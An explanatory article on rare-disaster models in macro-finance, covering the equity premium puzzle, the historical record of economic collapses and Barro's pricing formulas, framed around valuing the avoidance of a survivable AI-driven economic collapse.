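# Rare-disaster models in macro-finance and the value of avoiding an AI-driven economic collapse

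## The equity premium puzzle and the idea of pricing an AI collapse

Rare-disaster models attribute the high average return on stocks to a small yearly chance of a very large fall in consumption. They belong to macro-finance, the branch of economics that connects stock and bond prices with the whole economy. Thomas Rietz proposed the idea in 1988, and Robert Barro revived it in 2005 and 2006 with data on twentieth-century wars and depressions. Economists mostly use the models to explain asset prices, but the same equations also give an estimate of how much people would give up to eliminate the risk of a collapse. They could therefore be applied to the newer question of how much it would be worth to avoid an AI-driven economic collapse that people survive.

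### Consumption and risk aversion

Consumption means the goods and services people use up in a year (food, housing, travel, medical care), usually measured per person and adjusted for inflation. Long records of consumption are scarce, so economists often use GDP per person instead, which is a country's total output divided by its population.

An extra unit of consumption is worth more to someone who has little than to someone who has a lot. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and the standard way to write it down is the power utility function:

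u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

Here C is consumption and γ (gamma) is relative risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of an extra unit rises as consumption falls. At γ = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of C. The value of one more unit is the slope of the function, C^(−γ). If a person loses half of their consumption, one more unit becomes twice as valuable to them at γ = 1 and sixteen times as valuable at γ = 4, since 2^4 = 16.

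### The puzzle

Stocks tend to lose value when the economy does badly, which is when people most need the money. Safe government debt holds up better. People should therefore want a higher average return to hold stocks, and they do get one. The gap between the average return on stocks and the return on safe short-term government debt is called the equity premium, and the puzzle is why it is so large.

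Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, reported that between 1889 and 1978 American stocks returned 6.98 percent a year after inflation and safe short-term debt returned 0.80 percent, a premium of 6.18 percent. They then modeled about the simplest economy in which a premium could arise. It has one "stand-in" household with power utility, now usually called a representative agent, which stands for the whole economy, owns all its assets and consumes all its output. Each year this household's consumption either grows by 5.4 percent or shrinks by 1.8 percent. Those two values and the odds of moving between them reproduce the average, variability and year-to-year correlation of actual American consumption growth. Across every γ up to 10, and keeping only cases in which safe debt paid between 0 and 4 percent, the largest premium they could get was 0.35 percent.

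A shorter calculation gives the same result. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) puts the premium at γσ² when consumption has only ordinary fluctuations, where σ is the standard deviation of yearly consumption growth. With γ = 4 and σ = 0.02, a reasonable figure for rich countries since the 1950s, the premium is 0.0016, or roughly 0.2 percent a year. The observed average across the G7 countries is about 7 percent.

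The model can produce a 7 percent premium if γ is raised to 175, but the finance literature usually puts γ between 2 and 5. A γ of 175 is not realistic, because it implies that a person whose consumption fell by a tenth would value the next dollar about a hundred million times as much as before.

A high γ also makes the model's interest rates too high. Consumption grows over time, so people expect to be richer next year, and the higher γ is, the less they value an extra unit of consumption then. Mehra and Prescott point out that such people will save only at a high rate of interest. In Barro's version, the safe rate is 12.7 percent at γ = 4, while government bills have paid less than 2 percent. The problem comes partly from power utility, in which γ determines both how averse people are to risk and how willing they are to move consumption between years.

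### Rietz's answer

Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, kept Mehra and Prescott's household and its preferences but changed the risks it faced. In Mehra and Prescott's economy, consumption falls by 1.8 percent in the worst possible year. Rietz added a third kind of year, a very rare crash that cuts consumption drastically. Growth then returns to normal, but from the lower level, so recovery takes a long time.

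Stock owners in this economy know that a crash would destroy much of their stocks' value just when each remaining unit of consumption is worth the most to them, so they demand a high return in ordinary years. People accept a very low return on safe debt because it still pays out in a crash. If a century passes without a crash of that size, the historical record will contain high stock returns but no danger that would justify them. In Rietz's words, the owners were "compensated for the crashes that happened not to occur."

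Rietz worked through crashes of three sizes. These are some of the combinations that come close to the American averages:

| What happens in the crash year | Chance per year | γ | Equity premium | Return on safe debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption falls by a quarter | 1.4% | 8.85 | 6.49% | 0.84% |
| Consumption falls to half its normal level | 0.1% | 6.70 | 6.14% | 0.74% |
| Consumption falls to half its normal level | 0.3% | 5.30 | 6.15% | 0.89% |
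| Nearly all consumption disappears | 0.01% | 1.59 | 6.17% | 0.86% |

Deeper crashes require less risk aversion to produce the premium, even when they are far less likely. The row with the mildest crash, a fall of a quarter in one year, is the closest to American experience and needs a γ of nearly 9. Consumption per person in the United States fell 22 percent from 1929 to 1933, so this crash is roughly the Great Depression compressed into one year. *Disaster Risk and its Implications for Asset Pricing* (Tsai and Wachter, 2015) reports a similar result with later data and a lower target for the premium, 4.8 percent. Ordinary fluctuations alone would require a γ of about 102. Adding a 1 percent yearly chance of losing a quarter of consumption lowers that to 10.5, which many economists would still call too high.

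Rietz needed crashes that halve the economy to get γ down to about 5, and the United States had had none since 1889. Most economists set the idea aside. Barro (2005), in *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, counted 597 citations of Mehra and Prescott's article up to 2004 and 49 of Rietz's. Barro thought the main obstacle was that economists doubted crashes could be so large and so frequent, and he responded by compiling collapses that other countries had suffered, some deeper than 50 percent.

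### A collapse that people survive

A survivable AI collapse is a fall in consumption per person of at least 10 or 15 percent that AI causes and after which humanity and its economy continue. It could result from malfunction, misuse or conflict. For example, automated attacks could keep power grids and payment systems down for months, or AI systems could start a war or make one much worse.

Asset-pricing models treat extinction as a different kind of event from a disaster people survive, rather than as a 100 percent loss on the same scale. Barro's 2005 paper separates disasters in which output contracts sharply but "the world goes on", with the Great Depression as the model case, from the end of the world, such as an all-out nuclear war or an asteroid strike. When a survivable disaster becomes more likely, people save more and move from stocks into safe debt, because they may badly need the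 money later. The return on safe debt falls and the equity premium widens. When the end of the world becomes more likely, people have less reason to save, and stocks and bonds would be equally useless if it happened. Both returns rise by the same amount, so the equity premium does not change. Economists may therefore be able to infer from the equity premium how much people dislike deep poverty, but they cannot infer how much people dislike extinction.

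Economists have treated survivable disasters and human extinction as a single risk before. In 1988 Mehra and Prescott objected to Rietz's disaster theory. They argued that the danger of nuclear war must have been higher before the Cuban Missile Crisis than after it, yet real interest rates had not moved as the theory implied. Barro replied that a nuclear war could be either a disaster people survive or the end of the world. Those two possibilities push the safe interest rate in opposite directions, so the theory makes no clear prediction about their combined effect.

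In an intermediate case, people survive a collapse but every share and bond becomes void because no court or register is left to honour them. Barro notes that in a representative-agent model, a general loss of property rights has the same effect on asset prices as the end of the world. The risk of such a collapse would therefore have almost no effect on the equity premium, even though the difference between the two is enormous for the survivors.

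An AI collapse could kill a great many people and still be survivable in the sense above, and per-person figures can hide the deaths completely. If a catastrophe killed a third of the population and destroyed a third of consumption, consumption per person would not change. Pindyck and Martin (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, therefore treat death and "destruction", a cut in consumption, as different kinds of harm that a single catastrophe may combine. Rare-disaster models in the tradition of Rietz and Barro price only the destruction, so any value they give for avoiding an AI collapse leaves out the lives lost.

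Some of the best-known economic work on AI risk leaves out outcomes in which people survive but are poorer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) models a society deciding how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption but might end the world. If the world survives, everyone enjoys the higher consumption forever, so people end up either richer or dead. Risk aversion matters a good deal in that model, but only because it determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer than they are today. Pricing a survivable collapse requires the same utility function at consumption levels below today's, where the value of an extra unit rises steeply as consumption falls. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also prices extinction, and finds that a planner would often give up at least 10 percent of consumption a year to avoid even small risks of it. Such estimates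 can't be applied directly to a collapse because they rest on the value of being alive at all, rather than on how much worse off survivors would be.

### What one could borrow for AI

The usual measure of what a risk costs a society is its willingness to pay, the largest share of annual consumption it would permanently give up to remove the risk. A policy that could remove the risk at that price may not exist. Barro (2007), in *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs*, put willingness to pay as high as 20 percent of GDP for the kinds of disaster in the historical record.

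A simpler gamble shows how such large numbers arise. Suppose a society faces, for one year only, a 5 percent chance of losing a tenth of its consumption. The average loss is half a percent. With γ = 4, the society would pay about 0.6 percent of that year's consumption to avoid the gamble, barely more than the average loss. Now suppose it faces a 1 percent chance of losing half its consumption. The average loss is still half a percent, but the society would pay about 2.2 percent to avoid it. With γ = 1, it would pay only 0.7 percent. The higher γ is, the more extra the society would pay to avoid a deep loss rather than a shallow one with the same average.

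Doing this calculation for AI requires an annual probability of collapse, a distribution of possible losses and a value of γ. Disaster models contain all three, but the case for borrowing them is stronger for some than for others.

The case is weakest for the frequency of disasters. Barro's figure of 1.7 percent a year comes from counting wars and depressions in 35 countries over the twentieth century. No AI system capable of wrecking an economy existed in that period, so the record cannot be used to estimate how often one will cause a disaster. That probability has to come from another source, such as forecasts or arguments about the technology.

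There are reasons both for and against using past collapses to estimate the size distribution of losses from an AI collapse, meaning how the losses spread between moderate and extreme. Past collapses are relevant because how far output falls depends partly on things that have little to do with the cause, such as how easily firms find substitutes for what they have lost and how quickly governments restore power and transport. But most of the countries in the historical record had neighbours who could trade with them or help them rebuild, and an AI collapse might reach everywhere at once.

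Risk aversion (γ) has the strongest case for carrying over to AI, because it describes people rather than the thing that harms them. A family that loses half its consumption goes without the same things whether bombers or software disabled the power station. But economists can't observe γ directly, so they infer it from stock returns and assumptions about how often disasters happen and how large they are. In Rietz's results, the estimate falls from nearly 9 when a crash takes a quarter of consumption to about 5 when it takes half. A γ estimated this way therefore still depends on the history of past disasters, even if one believes that history is no guide to AI.

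## The historical record of economic collapses

### Barro's count for the twentieth century

Barro replaced Rietz's hypothetical crashes with real ones. He used the economic historian Angus Maddison's GDP estimates for the 35 countries with nearly unbroken data from before World War I: 20 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, plus eight countries in Latin America and seven in Asia. He then listed every fall in GDP per person of 15 percent or more.

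Barro measured each collapse by the whole loss from peak to trough, however many years it took. A country that enters a war doesn't know how long the war will last or how much it will destroy, so he treated the entire fall as one event of uncertain size instead of counting each bad year separately.

Barro's "Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century" (2006) counts 60 economic collapses in 35 countries over 100 years. That is 60 in 3,500 country-years, so the disaster probability p, the chance that a disaster begins in a given country in a given year, is 1.7 percent, or about one disaster every 58 years. The disaster size b, the fraction of GDP per person lost, ranged from 15 to 64 percent and averaged 29 percent. Twenty-four of the collapses were losses of 30 percent or more, and ten of those were 45 percent or more. The average loss rises to 35 percent if the trough is compared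 with where GDP per person would have been after trend growth of 2.5 percent a year.

Sorting Barro's list by cause gives the following totals:

| Event | Collapses | Largest fall in GDP per person |
|---|---|---|
| World War I | 13 | 35% (Austria, Finland) |
| Great Depression | 16 | 36% (Uruguay) |
| Spanish Civil War | 2 | 31% (Spain) |
| World War II | 18 | 64% (Germany, Greece) |
| Depressions after World War II | 11 | 30% (Peru, 1987–1992) |

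All ten collapses of 45 percent or more happened during World War II. Germany and Greece had the largest, followed by the Philippines and South Korea (59 percent each), Austria (58), Japan and the Netherlands (52 each), Taiwan (51), France (49) and Italy (45). Most of these countries were battlefields, bombing targets or occupied territory. Purely economic crises were shallower. Canada and Chile had the worst collapses of the Great Depression after Uruguay, each losing a third of GDP per person.

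Barro found five more falls of 15 percent or more but excluded them because they were the aftermaths of wars: Canada, Italy and the United Kingdom after World War I, and the United Kingdom and the United States after World War II. When a government stops buying weapons, measured GDP drops, but households need not consume any less. American GDP per person fell 28 percent between 1944 and 1947 on Maddison's figures, while consumer spending did not fall. Canada may be an exception, since Barro estimated that consumer spending per person there fell by about 18 percent. The models are used to value lost consumption, so it makes sense to exclude a fall in GDP that consists mainly of reduced military production.

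### Consumption since 1870

The same problem arises in reverse during a war. British GDP rose in both world wars while consumption fell by 17 percent each time, because so much output went to the military. Maddison's figures were also weakest for the years that mattered most. He assumed that Belgium's GDP moved in step with France's during both wars, and he interpolated Mexico's GDP smoothly across the Mexican Revolution, as if it had done no economic damage.

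In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, Barro and Ursúa (2008) assembled new annual data up to 2006 on consumer spending in 24 countries and GDP in 36. They also lowered the threshold for a disaster from a 15 percent decline to 10 percent. They found 95 consumption disasters, with an average loss of 22 percent and an average length of 3.6 years from peak to trough. They also found 152 GDP disasters, with an average loss of 21 percent.

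The yearly probability of entering a disaster, p, is the number of disasters divided by the number of normal years, since a country already in a disaster cannot enter one. For consumption that is 95 divided by 2,620, or 3.6 percent, and the figure for GDP is almost the same. This is twice Barro's original estimate, mainly because the lower threshold counts smaller losses. Counting only losses of 15 percent or more lowers p to 2.2 percent for consumption and 1.9 percent for GDP. Any calculation that uses these numbers needs p and the loss sizes to come from the same threshold. Pairing the 3.6 percent probability with the 29 percent average loss from the higher threshold would greatly overstate the danger.

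In the new data, too, much of the damage came from a few events. Across all the countries with usable consumption figures, including some with gaps, Barro and Ursúa attribute 23 disasters to World War II, with an average fall in consumption of 34 percent; 20 to World War I, averaging 24 percent; and 18 to the Great Depression, averaging 21 percent. Another 11 occurred in the 1920s, and the influenza epidemic of 1918–1920 may have contributed to some of those.

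After 1945 the rich countries had only nine consumption disasters. Four of them were in Iceland, partly because of trouble in its fishing industry. Poorer countries had 29, with an average decline in consumption of 19 percent, including those during the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s and the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s.

The case for a moderate γ depends heavily on wars. Eleven of the 95 disasters in the main sample reduced consumption by 40 percent or more. Nine came from the world wars, one from the Spanish Civil War, and one from Chile in the 1970s, around the time of its military takeover. These eleven generate about three quarters of the equity premium in Barro and Ursúa's model. Without the disasters in which the country was fighting a war, 66 remain, their average size drops to 17 percent, and γ has to rise from 3.5 to about 9 to match the observed premium.

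*Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursua, 2011), a later survey, extends the data to 28 countries for consumption and 40 for GDP. The additions include Russia, where consumption per person fell 71 percent through World War I, the revolution and the civil war, more than in any collapse in the earlier consumption sample. It fell 58 percent in World War II. The additions also include China, where GDP per person halved between 1936 and 1946. Russia's GDP per person fell 48 percent without a major war between 1989 and 1998, during the transition from communism.

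The larger sample has 125 consumption disasters and 183 GDP disasters, and their average sizes are almost the same as before. The 2008 financial crisis had added none by 2009, because none of the contractions it caused had reached 10 percent in either sample.

### How likely the deepest collapses are

If one uses the list of past collapses directly, one assumes that nothing worse than the worst recorded case can ever happen. Barro and Jin (2009), in *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, avoided this by fitting a smooth curve to the sizes. They worked with the ratio of normal consumption to consumption in the disaster:

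z = 1 / (1 − b)

A country that loses half its consumption has z = 2, one that loses three quarters has z = 4, and z grows without limit as the loss approaches 100 percent.

The curve they fitted has a power-law tail, which means that the chance of a collapse larger than a given z falls off as a power of z:

chance of exceeding z ∝ z^(−α)

The exponent α measures how quickly collapses become rarer as they get larger. A low α means a fat tail, where extreme losses are unlikely but their probability is not negligible. A single power-law curve predicted too few deep collapses, so Barro and Jin joined two together, one for moderate losses and one for severe losses. They estimated the dividing point from the data, and for consumption it was a loss of 27.5 percent. Of the 99 consumption disasters in their updated list, 77 lie below that point and 22 above it.

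In the form used in Barro and Ursua's 2011 survey, the exponent for the severe losses is about 4.2 for consumption and 3.5 for GDP. (The 2009 paper's figures are one higher because they describe the density of the distribution rather than the chance of exceeding a given size.) With α = 4.2, each doubling of z makes a collapse of at least that size 2^4.2, or about 18, times less likely, so losing at least three quarters of consumption is about 18 times rarer than losing at least half. Combined with Barro and Jin's disaster probability of 3.8 percent, the fitted curve implies that a given country has about a 0.18 percent chance per year of entering a collapse that takes at least half its consumption, or once in roughly 550 years.

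Pricing disasters also requires the value of an extra unit of consumption during one. Under power utility, this is (1 − b)^(−γ), or z^γ, times its normal value. The average over all possible disasters weights each value of z^γ by its probability. Each time z doubles, an extra unit becomes 2^γ times as valuable, but collapses of that size become 2^α times as rare, so each doubling contributes 2^(γ−α) times as much to the average as the one before.

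With γ = 3 and α = 4.2, that factor is about 0.44, so each step into the tail adds less than the one before and the total is finite. With γ = 5, it is about 1.74, so each step adds more and the total is infinite. α therefore has to exceed γ. Otherwise, the model predicts an infinite equity premium, and its price for disaster risk depends mostly on collapses far worse than any on record.

Barro and Jin then estimated the γ that reproduces an equity premium of about 5 percent, the historical premium after adjusting for corporate borrowing. They got about 3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 4. Barro and Ursúa, who used the recorded sizes directly, had needed 3.5. Barro and Jin's estimate is lower because the curve allows for some collapses worse than any in the sample and, as in Rietz's results, less risk aversion is needed to explain the premium when crashes are deeper.

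The upper end of that interval is less informative than it looks. Because the real equity premium is finite, this method can never return a γ above α, whatever people's preferences are. The estimate of α is also uncertain, because the consumption figure depends mostly on 22 severe collapses. Its 95 percent interval, converted to the form used here, runs from about 2.7 to 6.1. A γ of 4, chosen on other grounds, would give a finite answer with the consumption exponent of 4.2 and an infinite one with the GDP exponent of 3.5, even though both exponents come from largely the same history.

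The econometrician Christopher Sims raised a similar worry in the discussion printed with Barro and Ursúa's paper. The largest recorded collapses are around 70 percent, and Sims said it was unclear whether the distribution tapers off slowly towards that size or drops sharply. The two possibilities have very different consequences for asset prices.

### How long collapses last and how much countries recover

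Barro's models, like Rietz's, treat a disaster as a sudden, permanent drop in the level of consumption. Real disasters often don't fit this assumption, and two economists in the same discussion objected to different parts of it.

George Constantinides objected to treating disasters as sudden. American consumption fell by 6.4, 3.9, 9.5 and 2.8 percent in the four years after 1929, and treating these declines as a single drop makes them look much more frightening to an investor than any one year's decline was. Constantinides calculated that, after correcting for this, disasters explain less than a quarter of the equity premium. William Nordhaus objected to treating the losses as permanent, because countries appeared from the graphs to have returned towards their old growth paths after the major wars.

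As a rough check, Barro and Ursúa smoothed each country's series so that only persistent declines counted, which also removed many temporary errors in the data. The number of consumption disasters fell from 95 to 43, though their average size stayed about the same. More than half of the original events were therefore brief, or possibly mismeasured.

Nakamura, Steinsson, Barro and Ursúa gave a fuller answer in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (2010). They used the consumption data for 24 countries from 1890 onwards and split each country's consumption into a potential level to which it tends to return, a temporary gap that a disaster opens below that level, and ordinary noise. In each year of a disaster, one random shock lowers consumption temporarily and another changes the potential level permanently. The permanent change can be positive, since a crisis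 sometimes leads to better institutions. The fitted model gives a probability that each country was in a disaster in each year, so it needs no fixed threshold of 10 or 15 percent.

Nakamura, Steinsson, Barro and Ursúa (2013) estimate that disasters last about six years on average, although half are over within four. Consumption falls by about 30 percent on average, and roughly half of that fall is later reversed, leaving consumption about 15 percent below where it would have been without the disaster. These falls are measured relative to trend growth, so they are not directly comparable with Barro and Ursúa's earlier estimate of an average fall of 22 percent.

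Outcomes vary widely around the average. French consumption fell by more than half at its lowest point during World War II, but Nakamura and colleagues estimate a permanent loss of only about 7 percent. The pattern was similar in most of Europe. For South Korea, which went from World War II into the Korean War, they estimate a permanent loss of 48 percent. For the United States in the Great Depression, they find a fall of 26 percent, of which 14 percentage points were permanent.

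People at the start of a disaster cannot know which of these paths they are on. In the estimated model, there is a non-trivial chance that 20 to 25 years later consumption will still be less than half of what it would have been without the disaster. The value of avoiding a collapse depends on how long people stay poor as well as on how poor they become. Once Nakamura and colleagues allow for slow declines and partial recoveries, the γ they need to match the equity premium rises to 6.4, about twice Barro and Jin's estimate.

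The recovery estimate depends on how the model treats the decades after 1945, when many countries grew unusually fast. The model allows each country's trend growth rate to change in 1946 and again in 1973, so it counts some of the rapid post-war growth as a faster trend rather than as recovery from the war. If that growth was in fact recovery, the wars did less lasting damage than the model estimates.

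### How much evidence the record contains

Of the 60 collapses recorded in 35 countries, 47 belong to the two world wars and the Great Depression, so many of them are not independent observations. In the 2008 discussion, Lawrence Summers asked how much one learns by adding countries that went through the same war together. He compared it to treating North and South Carolina as separate observations in a study of the United States.

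The estimates of Nakamura and colleagues support his point. In their model, a worldwide disaster has a 3.7 percent chance of beginning each year, and each country then has a 62 percent chance of entering it. In other years, a country has only a 0.6 percent chance of entering a disaster by itself. Together, these figures give each country a yearly risk of 2.8 percent, about four fifths of it from worldwide shocks. Their model clearly identifies only three such shocks, the two world wars and the Depression.

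This makes a large difference to p. If the 60 collapses were independent, a standard 95 percent interval for their frequency would be about 1.3 to 2.2 percent a year. Three independent shocks in a century would give an interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 percent a year. Barro noted this alternative way of counting in his 2006 paper and put the frequency of global shocks at 3 percent a year. He added that roughly half of the countries escaped a 15 percent loss in these shocks, so the average size would have to include their smaller losses.

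Pooling countries also means assuming that all these disasters come from the same underlying process. Olivier Blanchard, commenting on Barro and Ursúa's paper, thought this unlikely. A war on a country's own soil cuts both output and consumption, while a war abroad can raise output even as consumption falls. In Portugal's revolution of 1974, consumption rose by 7 percent before falling in later years, and in the German hyperinflation of 1923, government bills lost almost all their value. The chance of each kind of event also changes over time, so an average over all of them may not describe the risk a particular country faces today.

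Pooling data across countries makes sense because a single country's history contains too few disasters to learn from, and the United States, which economists study most, has been lucky. It has had just two consumption disasters since 1870, with low points in 1921 and 1933. Nakamura and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen country with average risk would have a 12 percent chance of avoiding disaster for 72 years, and that at least one of 24 countries would probably do so. The calm since the Depression is therefore weak evidence that the United States is safer than other countries.

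The record also has gaps, which tend to fall during the worst crises because governments under invasion keep poor records. Malaysia and Singapore have figures from 1900 onwards but none for most of the 1940s. Barro and Ursúa dropped both countries entirely, because keeping only the quieter years would have made disasters look rarer than they were. They also left Austria out of the consumption sample because its figures break off towards the end of each world war.

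Barro's sample leaves out some extreme cases because their records start too late. He mentions Iraq, whose GDP per person fell 75 percent between 1987 and 1991, a larger fall than any in his sample. He also counted 25 falls of 15 percent or more in former communist countries during the 1990s. Researchers have since filled part of the gap by adding Russia, China and Turkey.

Archival work cannot fill every gap in the historical record. Barro and Ursua point out in their survey that economies that came close to total destruction are unlikely to have data at all. Every country in the sample kept enough of its institutions, or rebuilt them soon enough, for someone to reconstruct its accounts decades later. A worldwide collapse that ended record-keeping could not appear in the data, so its absence is very weak evidence about how likely one is.

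## How the disaster model explains asset prices

### The economy in the model

Barro's model uses an imaginary economy that the economist Robert Lucas devised in 1978. All output is fruit from a fixed number of trees. Households cannot store fruit or plant more trees, so they eat the whole crop every year and consumption equals GDP. A share of stock is a claim on the fruit of a tree, and a government bill is a promise of a set amount of fruit. Prices adjust until the representative agent is willing to own all the trees.

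Output Y changes from one year to the next according to

log Y(t+1) = log Y(t) + g + u(t+1) + v(t+1)

Here g is growth in an ordinary year, which Barro set at 2.5 percent. The term u stands for ordinary booms and recessions and is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.02. The term v stands for disasters. It is zero in most years, but with probability p it equals log(1 − b), meaning output drops at once by the fraction b. The values of p and b come from the historical count in the previous section, where p is 1.7 percent a year and b ranges from 15 to 64 percent, with an average of 29 percent.

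Economists call this process a random walk. Output does not tend to return to its old path, so every loss is permanent. To test this, Barro compared the variance of growth over 20 years with the variance over one year. The 20-year variance, divided by 20, should equal the one-year variance if shocks are permanent, and should be smaller if economies return to a fixed trend. The median ratio of the first to the second across 19 rich countries was 1.00. The American ratio, 0.42, was the lowest, because the United States happened to return to its old trend after the Depression and World War II. This is good evidence against a fixed trend, but it does not rule out the partial recoveries that Nakamura and colleagues found.

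The model has no sudden windfalls to balance the disasters, but adding them would make little difference. At γ = 4, halving consumption raises the value of an extra unit of consumption from 1 to 16, while doubling consumption lowers it only from 1 to 1/16.

### From the household's choice to the equity premium

The household decides how much to invest by comparing consumption now with consumption later. At the best choice, the following holds for every asset:

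C(t)^(−γ) = [1/(1+ρ)] × E[C(t+1)^(−γ) × R]

R is the amount that one invested unit pays back next year, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future just because it is later, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The left side is the value of consuming one unit today, and the right side is the value of investing it and consuming the proceeds next year. If the right side were larger, people would buy more of the asset and push up its price until the two sides matched. Payments that arrive when consumption is low get a large weight, so people will hold an asset that pays out then even if its average return is poor.

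Write G for next year's consumption divided by this year's. A safe bill pays the same amount whatever happens, so its return is (1+ρ) / E[G^(−γ)]. A share in next year's crop pays in proportion to G, and its average return is (1+ρ) × E[G] / E[G^(1−γ)]. Dividing the second by the first gives

E[G] × E[G^(−γ)] / E[G^(1−γ)]

The discount rate ρ has dropped out. The equity premium is the logarithm of this ratio, and when one takes it, ordinary growth g cancels too. The normal fluctuations leave γσ². Over a short period, disasters change the logarithm of each average by p times their average effect. They add −p × E(b) through E[G] and p × [E(1−b)^(−γ) − 1] through E[G^(−γ)]. The average in the denominator enters with a minus sign, so it adds −p × [E(1−b)^(1−γ) − 1]. The sum is Barro's formula:

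equity premium = γσ² + p × [E(1−b)^(−γ) − E(1−b)^(1−γ) − E(b)]

The first term, γσ², is the reward for bearing ordinary fluctuations, and it is all that Mehra and Prescott's economy had to offer.

In a disaster, a bill that promises one unit still pays in full, and each unit is worth (1−b)^(−γ) times as much as in normal times. The average value of the bill's payment is therefore E(1−b)^(−γ). A share that would have paid one unit pays only 1 − b, so the average value of its payment is E(1−b)^(1−γ). The difference between these averages is the advantage of holding the bill rather than the share in a disaster.

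Part of that advantage has nothing to do with risk aversion. Shares lose E(b) on average in a disaster, so even people who cared only about average payoffs would pay less for them. The formula subtracts E(b) because the premium measures only the extra return people want for bearing risk. With γ = 0, the bracket becomes 1 − (1 − E(b)) − E(b), which is zero.

With γ = 4 and the historical disaster sizes, Barro gives 7.69 for the first average, 4.05 for the second and 0.29 for E(b), so the bracket is 7.69 − 4.05 − 0.29 = 3.35. Multiplying by the disaster probability, p = 0.017, gives 0.057, and ordinary fluctuations add 4 × 0.02² = 0.0016. The premium is about 5.9 percent a year, and disasters account for all but 0.16 percentage points of it.

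Barro and Jin write the disaster part more compactly, as p times the average of

b × [(1−b)^(−γ) − 1]

The first factor is the fraction of value that shares lose in a disaster, which in this model equals the fall in consumption. The second is how far the value of an extra unit of consumption rises above normal. A large premium requires both to be large in the same event. Tsai and Wachter derive the more general result that the disaster premium on any asset depends on how its price moves together with the value of an extra unit of consumption. An asset that gained value in disasters would have a negative premium, because people would accept a lower return on it than on a safe bill, much as they pay for insurance.

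The risk of disaster also lowers the safe interest rate, whose low level is the other half of Mehra and Prescott's puzzle. In this model, with γ = 4 and ρ = 0.03, a 1.7 percent yearly chance of disaster lowers this rate from 12.7 to about 1.3 percent, because people want savings that will still be there after a collapse. The average return on shares falls less, from 12.8 to 7.1 percent, so the premium widens.

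The disaster part of the formula stays the same when people can save. Barro showed this in a second version of the model, in which households can plant some of their fruit as new trees and disasters destroy trees instead of lowering their yield.

### Bills that fail and companies that borrow

Barro's 2006 paper has a baseline premium of only 3.6 percent, although it uses the same γ, p and disaster sizes. The difference is that government bills in the 2006 model are not fully safe. Barro had collected the returns on stocks and bills during as many of the historical collapses as possible and found that bills protected their owners in depressions but not in the world wars:

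| Period | Average yearly return on stocks, after inflation | Average yearly return on bills, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Great Depression | −15.3% | +7.5% |
| Depressions after World War II | −27.8% | +6.7% |
| World War I | −16.0% | −9.0% |
| World War II | −13.5% | −18.0% |

Each average covers only three to nine countries, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the contrast between depressions and wars is large. Governments usually repaid their war debts in money that inflation had made less valuable, which economists treat as a partial default. They rarely refused outright to repay.

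Barro judged that 25 of the 60 collapses involved a partial default of this kind, mostly in countries that took a direct part in a major war. The model therefore assumes that bills default in 40 percent of disasters and then lose the same fraction b as shares. These defaults do not make the household poorer, because it gets the defaulted money back as a lump sum. But bills have no advantage over shares in those disasters, so only the other 60 percent contribute to the premium. The premium is then 0.6 × 5.7 percent plus 0.16 percent for ordinary fluctuations, or 3.6 percent.

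The 3.6 percent premium applies to a company with no debt. Real companies borrow, and lenders must be repaid before shareholders, so shareholders bear most of any fall in the company's value. American companies outside finance had about 50 cents of debt for every dollar of equity, so each dollar of equity carries the risk of $1.50 of assets. Multiplying by 1.5 raises the premium to 5.4 percent. The average premium in the G7 countries was about 7 percent.

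Barro suggested that the remaining gap might close if profits fall by more than output in bad times, for instance because wages take a larger share. Doubling the premium instead of multiplying it by 1.5 would give 7.2 percent. But Barro did not model this mechanism, so the close match at 7.2 percent illustrates his suggestion and should not count as evidence for the model.

Barro's 2009 paper leaves out partial default. For shares in a company without debt, its model gives an equity premium of 2.6 percent at γ = 3, 3.9 percent at γ = 3.5 and 5.9 percent at γ = 4. The comparable observed premium, after removing the effect of borrowing, is about 4.3 percent across 11 countries since 1880, or slightly more, since a truly safe asset would have paid less than bills did. The best fit is therefore a γ between 3.5 and 4.

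The γ inferred from the market therefore depends on whether bills can default in a disaster. To match a 7 percent premium on the shares of indebted companies, γ has to be 4.3 if bills default in 40 percent of disasters and about 3.7 if they never default. Tsai and Wachter find a similar effect with Barro and Ursúa's consumption data. At γ = 4, their premium is 7.2 percent when bills are safe and 4.4 percent when they can default.

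### Two checks on the 2006 result

Rietz had suggested that American shareholders earned so much partly because the crashes they feared never came. In Barro's model, this luck explains little of the equity premium. The 2006 baseline premium would average 3.9 percent over a period without disasters and 3.6 percent over a period with the usual number. Nearly all of the premium is compensation for risk, which shareholders would keep earning over the long run even if disasters occurred at the expected rate.

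Barro also checked whether it matters that real disasters take years. Measuring losses against trend growth, which raises their average to 35 percent, lifts the premium from 3.6 to 6.4 percent. Making each period in the model last five years instead of an instant then lowers it to 3.8 percent. The two corrections nearly cancel, so the premium stays close to that of the simple version. The whole loss still arrives within a single period, so the check does not fully answer Constantinides's objection that consumers in the Depression faced several smaller falls in a row.

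### Why the largest disasters matter most

The premium depends far more on how large disasters are than on how often they happen. Barro worked out what it would take to reach a 7 percent premium, with borrowing and partial default included, under different assumptions about size:

| Size of disasters | γ needed if p is 1.7% | p needed if γ is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every disaster takes 25% | 10.0 | 13.9% |
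| Historical sizes (average 29%) | 4.3 | 2.2% |
| Every disaster takes 50% | 3.3 | 1.0% |

At γ = 4, disasters that each took a quarter of output would have to strike about once every seven years to justify the equity premium, while disasters that each took half would have to strike only once a century. Doubling the size of disasters therefore raises the premium about as much as making them fourteen times as frequent.

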